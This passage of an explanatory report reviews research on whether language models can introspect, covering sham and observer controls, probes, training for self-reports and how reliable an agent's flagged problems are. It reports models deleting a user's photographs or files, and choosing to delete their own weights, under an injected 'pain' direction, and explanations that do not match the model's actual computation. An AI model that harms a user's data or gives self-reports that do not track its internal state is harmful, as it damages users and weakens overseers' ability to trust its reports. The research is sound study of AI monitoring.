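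The two studies are compatible, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, whereas Song and colleagues tested models without such training. But Binder and colleagues deliberately compared models that behaved differently, so a model's advantage in predicting itself could come partly from the other model being dissimilar. Repeating their experiment with a nearly identical second model would show how much of the advantage remains.

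Later studies have also disagreed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. Both improved, but neither judged claims about its own behaviour better than the other model did after training on the same data. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), success depended at least as much on the explaining model's general ability as on whether it was explaining itself.

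*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite. Researchers replaced a model's explanation of its answer with one from another model that had given the same answer. Other models predicted the first model's behaviour better with the original explanations. This was true for every family of models, including Gemma 3, whose models don't write out reasoning before answering. But the replacement explanations always came from a different family, where one would expect similarity to matter most.

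A model's report can depend on the state it describes even if the model has no special knowledge of that state. Temperature, for example, is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A higher temperature makes the text stranger, so the model can report a high temperature just by reading its own text. Song and others tested this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025). According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a model asked for a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting, and another model that saw the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as well.

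General self-descriptions also need to be compared with how other agents behave. If the coding agent says it usually runs the tests before finishing, this may be true, but it is also true of most coding agents. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' statements about how often they behave in certain ways with estimates based on other models' behaviour, and concludes that the self-descriptions are generic. More capable models did no better. A November review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

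### Comparing an explanation with the computation

Predicting an answer correctly doesn't show that a model can explain how it produced the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

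Claude's answer was right and its explanation describes a correct way to add, so comparing the explanation with its behaviour would have revealed nothing wrong. Claude had learned to add and had learned how people describe addition, but it apparently had not connected the two.

Researchers can rarely trace a computation in this much detail. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked instead for a sign that the same parts of a model produce both its decisions and its reports about them. They trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden weights for five attributes, and the score of an option was

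U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

where pᵢ is the weight for attribute *i*. Suppose Samsa gives noise a weight of −100 and price a weight of −40, and the machines are otherwise identical. Machine A is 20 per cent of the way up the range for noise and 70 per cent of the way up for price, so it scores −20 − 28 = −48. Machine B is at 60 and 30 per cent, so it scores −60 − 12 = −72, and Samsa should choose A. The model learned only from choices like this and never saw the weights.

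Atkinson and colleagues estimated the weights behind the model's choices, then asked it in separate conversations what weights it had used. Early in training, the estimated weights already had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct weights, but the weights the model reported had a correlation of only 0.25 with the estimated ones. These correlations later rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports.

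By then, the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made them available to the parts of the model that produce descriptions. In a smaller model with 40 layers, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made the reports much more accurate than training all of them, which fits this explanation.

They then trained 32 pairs of models, each on one new character. One model in each pair started from the early version of Qwen and the other from the late version. Both made good choices, but only the model built on the late version described them accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each trained component contributed to its choices and to its reports, then scored how similar the two sets of contributions were. A score of 1 means that the components contribute to both in the same proportions, and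 0 means that the two sets are unrelated.

The models with accurate reports averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer components to recover a given share of their normal performance.

This check doesn't require anyone to know whether the report is true, or even to understand it, so it would be useful for reports about things nobody can observe directly. But it isn't yet accurate enough to judge a single model. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a cut-off of 0.2 would wrongly reject about 30 per cent of the models with accurate reports and wrongly accept about 12 per cent of the others. All the accurate models started from the same late version of Qwen, so some other effect of longer training may have contributed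 to the difference. A stronger test would use accurate and inaccurate models from many separate training runs.

### Sham, matched and observer controls

Even when researchers know how they have altered a model's internal state, a correct report can have several explanations. Emilio Ferrara, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, designed *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* to rule them out using three controls:

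| Control | What the researcher does | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sham | Asks the same question without altering anything | The model tends to say yes |
| Matched impact | Makes a random change that disrupts the output equally | The model notices only general disruption |
| Observer | Shows an unaltered model the visible text | The text reveals the change |

Ferrara adjusted the random change until it altered the next-token probabilities by about as much as the real one did. Matching the size of the two changes would not have been enough, because most random directions have little effect on a model. The model might then appear to identify a particular change when it had only detected which of the two was more disruptive.

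Ferrara tested eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters, and none could tell real alterations from shams. Every readable answer from Qwen2.5-7B was that nothing had changed, while Mistral-7B reported a change on 95 per cent of altered trials and 90 per cent of sham trials. Several models reported a change more often after a random disturbance than after the intended one.

An experiment may miss an effect because it is too weak, so Ferrara calculated the largest effect that would fit the data. On 11,216 pairs of trials with Qwen and Mistral, the two models he studied most closely, AUROC was 0.5007, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The results ruled out an advantage of more than 0.15 percentage points. The specially trained model, a copy of Qwen, correctly classified 100 altered trials and 100 shams using directions it had never seen, so the experiment could detect the ability when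 a model had it.

Ferrara's controls were less complete than his design called for. He closely matched the disruption caused by the random and real changes only for Qwen. For Mistral, the random change was about 40 per cent more disruptive, and for the other six models he matched only the size of the changes. The only observer was another copy of the same model, although the design also called for a stronger model and a trained classifier. These gaps would matter more if a model had appeared to succeed, because the missing controls might have revealed another explanation for its success.

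The result also depends on the question. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that altering small models made them answer yes more often to almost any question. The effect on the question about an injected thought correlated at 0.999 with the effect on factual questions whose correct answer was no. When asked which sentence had changed, even a 2-billion-parameter model did well above chance. Zou and colleagues' models could also locate an altered word. Ferrara's results are therefore good evidence against trusting small models' answers to "did anything change?", but they don't show that such models can't report anything about their states.

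### Information that a model doesn't report

Ferrara also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. At the altered layer, the probes distinguished real alterations from shams with 95.8 per cent accuracy in Qwen and 75 per cent in Mistral. At later layers, close to where the model forms its answer, they made no errors on the 48 test examples. Nothing in the models' wording indicated whether an alteration was real, but Qwen's stated confidence did to some extent. When Qwen said that nothing had changed, its confidence averaged 0.86 on shams and 0.62 after an alteration.

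In November 2026, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined the same gap over the course of a model's training (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*). They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence it was. They trained a probe to answer the same question from the model's activations:

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
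|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Guessing | 11.1% | 11.1% |

The information was thus available long before the model could report it. A probe could identify the sentence 37.2 per cent of the time even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing, because attention passes traces of a change to later positions whether or not the network uses them. A probe can therefore recover information that the network itself does not use.

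A successful probe therefore shows that the information is present, not that the model monitors it. But a wrong answer doesn't show that a model lacks the ability in general, because accuracy can depend on which layer is altered. The finished OLMo model was right 89.6 per cent of the time when Rubin and colleagues altered the first layer, but 37.7 per cent when they made an equally strong change six layers later. Ferrara's main experiments altered layer 16. In a smaller set covering other layers, Ferrara still found no ability to detect alterations, but mostly asked the model whether something had changed, not where in the text.

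### An injected pain state

A model may have no words for an arbitrary change to its activations. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, the November 2026 pain experiment mentioned earlier, Ferrara used a state with a clearer meaning. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found a direction in open models that separated descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other unpleasant things. Adding this direction to the activations also made some models choose to delete a user's photographs or their own weights.

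Ferrara added this direction to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 32B while they worked on neutral tasks. He then asked each model whether anything had changed and offered five answers: pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional content, or nothing. As a control, he gave the model the same conversation, including the answer it had written with the direction added, but without the direction. The text was identical, so any difference between the two reports had to come from the internal state.

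The state had almost no effect on the reports. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models never reported pain in 35 of the 36 combinations of model, question wording and strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 from the text alone. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model never named pain in 2,880 trials. Additional training that removed some models' habit of denying feelings made little difference.

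Yet a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy at the point where the models began their reports. The state also affected what they did. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the Qwen models deleted the photographs this often:

| Model | With the pain direction | With the sadness direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 20% |
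| Qwen2.5 7B, denials removed | 30% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, denials removed | 83% | 16% |

Some of this behaviour was not specific to pain. In another version, one button promised relief but deleted the user's files, and the other did nothing. The pain direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of deleting files from 3.5 to 48 per cent, but the sadness direction raised it to 40 per cent and a random direction to 36 per cent. The order of the options also had a large effect. Under the pain direction, the 32-billion-parameter model deleted the files 67 per cent of the time when that option came first and 9 per cent when it came second.

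Ferrara also kept the direction active while the models answered. At about the strength used in the original research, the models named pain in at most 1.9 per cent of reports. At a much higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8 per cent of reports about itself, and in 38.3 per cent of its judgements of the emotional tone of a neutral passage by someone else. Llama's reports about itself therefore do not show introspection, because the direction affected what Llama wrote about emotion in general.

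Calling the state "pain" may be partly wrong. With the direction active, Llama completed the words "I feel" by calling itself guilty or worthless, and never mentioned physical pain. A model in that state might have good reason not to choose "pain" from a list. But the models usually said that nothing had changed, and letting smaller models describe their state freely didn't help, so the label can't fully explain why the models failed to report the state.

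Unaltered copies sometimes recognised pain better than the altered models did. At the highest strength, unaltered copies that read the altered answers as someone else's writing recognised pain in 15 to 79 per cent of them, depending on the model. When Ferrara gave unaltered copies the same text as their own and asked about their own state, they almost never named pain. An observer control can therefore seem much weaker than it should if the observer is asked about its own state instead of the writer's.

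### Training for better reports

If a model has an internal state that it doesn't report, training might teach it to report that state. Training might also teach it to produce plausible reports based on something other than the state. Nguyen and colleagues' models, for example, learned to disown inserted answers more accurately but became no better at reporting whether anyone had tampered with them.

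In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features represented, how changes to their activations would affect the output, and which words in the input had influenced it. They used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. After tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these types to some degree. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even a much more capable one. Because the researchers had measured the internal effects that the answers described, these results are better evidence of improved reports than a more convincing account of the model's reasoning would be.

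Hahami and colleagues trained small models to say which sentence had been altered, using examples made by altering the models' own activations. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters improved, and their scores on standard tests barely changed.

Ferrara's pain experiments show how narrow such improvements can be. Trained models could name the injected pain state without error. But a copy of Qwen trained on six states named those every time and five new ones in at most 6 per cent of trials. It called sadness "pain" every time. The training never rewarded the names of the new states, so it may have taught the model to avoid them. Either way, the model hadn't learned to describe its state in general.

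There is some evidence that training can do more than teach models fixed answers. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models on explanations of similar models' behaviour. The trained models' explanations often matched their own current behaviour better than that of the models they had learned from, which would not be expected if they had merely imitated their training examples. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour.

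A LessWrong post on training models to explain their behaviour points out that most such research uses a simple test, in which the researcher adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model admits that the hint changed its answer. This test involves only one possible cause and one effect. But if a user asks why a coding agent wrote insecure code, there could be countless causes. According to the post, no training for causal explanations was known to have carried over to a genuinely new task.

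Training also creates a problem that Morris and Plunkett (2025) call causal bypassing, in which a report is true but doesn't depend on the state it describes. The models that learned to gamble and then called themselves risk-takers may be an example.

One response is to alter internal states during training and reward reports that follow the alterations. Tang and colleagues did this in a 2026 study described by Rubin and colleagues. Tang's group found that accurate reports of an internal signal could depend on other information correlated with it, and that training with altered states reduced this dependence. For example, if the coding agent usually has low confidence on long tasks, it could learn to report low confidence whenever a task is long. Artificially lowering its confidence on short tasks would make that shortcut fail.

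### Putting the checks together

No single comparison rules out every other explanation. Suppose that researchers want to know whether the coding agent can report which of three files its processing currently favours: the test results, the date parser or the user's instructions. They could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the question and the scoring beforehand.** The agent picks one of three files, with the labels shuffled on each trial. In Ferrara's first study, counting unreadable answers as failures instead of leaving them out moved d′ on the main comparison from 0.004 to −0.12, so this choice can matter more than the effect.
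2. **Alter the state without changing the text.** The researchers raise the influence of one file and run the same number of trials with no change and with equally disruptive random changes.
3. **Check that the information reaches the answer.** A probe shows whether the altered state is still readable where the report begins. A copy of the agent trained to report it shows whether the experiment can register a success.
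4. **Compare the agent with outsiders.** One observer reads the log, and a near twin trains on the same examples of the agent's behaviour. The agent should do better than both, especially where the twin behaves differently.
5. **Vary the examples in the prompt.** Konrad (2026), in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, altered models' emotional states and showed them sample reports that belonged to a different state. The models' own reports moved towards the samples, although their altered state hadn't changed.
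6. **Change the agent's behaviour after training.** If the agent starts to favour different files, its reports should change with it.
7. **Alter the suspected self-model.** The researchers find a representation that seems to describe the agent's attention and change only that.

Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness*, propose the last step as a test for language models. They argue that if disturbing a candidate self-model predictably shifts both what the language model prioritises and what it reports, its reports refer to something inside it and don't just repeat human self-description. Researchers have already removed attention schemas from small agents, but those agents couldn't report anything.

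The direction of the shifts matters as much as whether they happen together. Suppose that the agent is concentrating on the test results and needs to continue doing so. The researchers change the candidate representation to show the date parser instead. What happens next depends on what they have changed:

| What the representation is | The agent reports attending to | The agent's attention |
|---|---|---|
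| A model of its attention | The parser | Moves further towards the tests, to correct an error that doesn't exist |
| A representation of the parser as a topic | The parser | Moves towards the parser |
| A tendency to use the word "parser" | The parser | Stays where it was |

Attention and reports would both change in the first two cases, but the agent would be using the representation as a model of its attention only in the first. Normandale and colleagues haven't specified this comparison or run the test. The hardest part would be finding a suitable representation in a large language model, because nobody knows whether one exists or which layers to search.

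They call the proposal a test for consciousness, but say that modelling one's own attention may not be enough for felt experience.

### How often a positive report is right

A company also needs to know what to do when an agent that has passed such tests reports a problem. This depends on how often problems occur. Suppose that something disturbs the coding agent's activations in 1 of every 100 runs. The agent reports 40 per cent of these disturbances, and also reports one in 1 per cent of normal runs. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

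| | Reports a disturbance | Reports nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed runs | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Normal runs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 139 | 9,861 | 10,000 |

Only 40 of the 139 reports are right, or about 29 per cent. In general, the share of positive reports that are right is

Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-positive rate and *p* is the share of runs with a disturbance. In an experiment that disturbs half of all runs, the same agent's positive reports would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

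The reports would still be useful. Inspecting the 139 flagged runs would find 40 disturbances, while inspecting 139 runs at random would find one or two. But the company shouldn't discard an agent's work based on a report alone. It also shouldn't assume that an unflagged run was undisturbed, because the agent misses 60 of the 100 disturbances.

The false-positive rate matters most when disturbances are rare. About 80 per cent of positive reports would be right if the rate were 0.1 per cent, but only 12 per cent if it were 3 per cent. An experiment with 100 sham trials and no false positives can't distinguish these two rates. As a rule of thumb, if there are no false positives in *n* trials, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 0.1 per cent therefore takes about 3,000 trials.

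Raising the hit rate can make positive reports less reliable. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, it detected 63.8 per cent of injections with 7.3 per cent false positives. At those rates, if 1 run in 100 had an injection, only about 8 per cent of its positive reports would be right. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also reports that prompts that explained less about the experiment produced more false positives and fewer hits. The company would therefore have to measure both rates with its own prompt wording, on the kind of work the agent does.

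Asking the agent twice would help only if its mistakes were independent. Two positive reports in the example above would then be right about 94 per cent of the time. But an odd file that causes one false alarm will probably cause another when the agent rereads it. A probe trained on known disturbances would be a better second check, if the same files don't cause false alarms in the probe too.
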